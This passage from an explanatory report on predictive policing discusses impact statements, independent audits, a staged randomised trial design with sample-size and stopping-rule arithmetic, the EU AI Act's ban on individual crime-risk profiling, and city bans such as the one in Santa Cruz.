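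### Make police show their reasons first

In 2017 the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed that police publish an impact statement before adopting a forecasting system. He took the idea from American environmental law, which requires federal agencies to study the likely effects of a major project, such as a dam, and compare it with alternatives. A police force would compare how well the available systems work and how much they might discriminate, and the public could comment.

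An impact statement costs little compared with a bad purchase, but as with environmental impact statements, an agency can describe a harm accurately and go ahead anyway. A police force may also know too little to fill in the most important parts, such as how many extra stops to expect.

Speakers at the National Academies workshop suggested ways to get that information. Rashida Richardson, a law professor, wanted federal grants to require public evaluations before and after a force adopts a system. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist, wanted contracts to require outside audits and give independent researchers continuing access, so that a journalist or academic could check the system without an invitation.

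Auditors would also need the lists of boxes, patrol car location records and a record of every stop, including stops that found nothing. Publishing today's list could help burglars and harm the reputation of the listed streets. A force could avoid most of this harm by giving researchers the full data and publishing only older totals for larger areas.

### A trial that counts the stops

A good trial would measure both what happens on a single visit and what months of visits do to residents. These need different comparisons.

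To measure the long-term effects, a city could introduce the software in stages. One with 40 patrol beats, the areas to which it assigns officers, could start in ten chosen at random and add ten more every six months, using the beats still waiting as the comparison group. *Trusted residents and housing assistance to decrease violence exposure in New Haven* describes a similar design, in which a programme of housing support and counselling reaches six neighbourhoods one after another. Effects on schooling may take longer to appear, so some beats should wait several years.

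For single visits, the unit would be one box for one shift. In the beats that have the software, it might choose 120 boxes a day but send officers only a random half of them. The other 60 would show what happens in equally risky boxes without the instruction to visit. The number of boxes needed in each half is roughly

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates of some event with and without the instruction. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

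| Event | Without the instruction | With it | Boxes needed in each half | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes per 1,000 boxes | 12 | 9 | About 18,000 | About 305 |
| Stops per 1,000 boxes | 50 | 70 | About 2,400 | About 40 |

The crime figures are close to Jabri's estimates, and the stop figures are invented. The trial could detect the extra stops within six weeks but would need ten months to detect the fall in crime. In practice the trial would take longer, because the same boxes keep returning to the list, so each new day adds less information.

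To test a limit on minor stops as well, the city could apply it in a random half of the beats. The main outcomes would be:

- stops, searches, citations and arrests in each box and the boxes around it, with the age, race and home area of the people stopped
- fines and late fees that residents owe
- crime, measured by a survey of victims as well as police records
- waiting times for other emergency callers
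- school attendance, test scores and the views of residents, including teenagers

The survey of victims matters because police records can make a successful programme look like a failure. The criminologist Charlotte Gill pointed out at the National Academies workshop that people who come to trust the police may report more crimes.

The city also needs a rule for stopping the trial, and residents should help to set it before the trial begins. Suppose they would accept at most 10 extra stops for each serious crime prevented. After 100 days, each half has 6,000 boxes. Visits prevent an estimated 1 crime per 1,000 boxes, with a margin of error of about 3.7, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 4.7.

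If there are 20 extra stops per 1,000 boxes, the ratio could still be as low as 20 / 4.7, or about 4 stops per crime prevented, and the trial should continue. If there are 60, the lowest plausible ratio is about 13, which exceeds the limit, and the city should restrict stops or end the visits. Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely, so an outside board should use wider margins of error at the early reviews.

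### What the European Union bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans some forecasts about individuals. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if three conditions hold at once:

- Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
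- It does so "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not apply to a system that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

A forecast like PredPol's ranks squares on a map, so it doesn't meet the second condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the Commission doesn't apply the ban to forecasts about places if they don't profile individuals. A police force could still break the law if it used someone's address as part of a profile to predict whether that person would offend.

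The word "solely" also leaves room for argument about risk lists. In Pasco County, analysts combined a computer score with their own judgement, and a European force that did the same might argue that its list was legal. The Commission says any additional factor must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a quick human signature should not be enough. The first Chicago list would probably have fallen outside the ban for a different reason, because it predicted who would be murdered, not who would commit a crime.

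Whether the ban applies depends on how a system makes its prediction, regardless of how officials use it. A European city that chose men for jobs using only a score like READI's might therefore break the law, while a city that sent officers to stop drivers in every high-risk box would not break this part of it.

AI systems that assess individuals' risk of offending but don't meet all the conditions for the ban generally count as "high-risk", and will have to satisfy requirements such as human oversight. The relevant high-risk category covers the risk that a person will offend, so an ordinary map of burglary risk appears to fall outside both the ban and this category. The Future of Privacy Forum's suggestion that any system that escapes the ban will be high-risk therefore seems too broad.

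The ban became enforceable in August 2025. By early 2026, regulators had not announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act but left this ban unchanged. It also postponed the high-risk requirements for law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2030 for some systems intended for public authorities, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For now, European police can use many of these systems without meeting the new requirements.

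### City bans and national rules

Santa Cruz's 2020 ban covers forecasts about places as well as people. The city council can make an exception if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports a system and that the system will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans and Oakland soon passed bans too.

The Santa Cruz ban is a poor test of what bans achieve, because the city's police chief had already suspended the software in 2017. Los Angeles is no better, because it dropped PredPol in 2020, when the pandemic and the summer protests changed crime and policing. A simple comparison of arrests before and after couldn't separate the effect of dropping the software from the effects of those events.

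British and American national rules do less to restrict forecasts about places. The EU's AI Act does not bind British police. In the United States, a 2024 memo set minimum protections for federal agencies' use of AI, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. Neither memo directly governs city police.

Banning the software removes only what it adds to an analyst's map, including any extra crime prevention as well as any extra harm. Police could still use the analyst's map to send officers to Box A.
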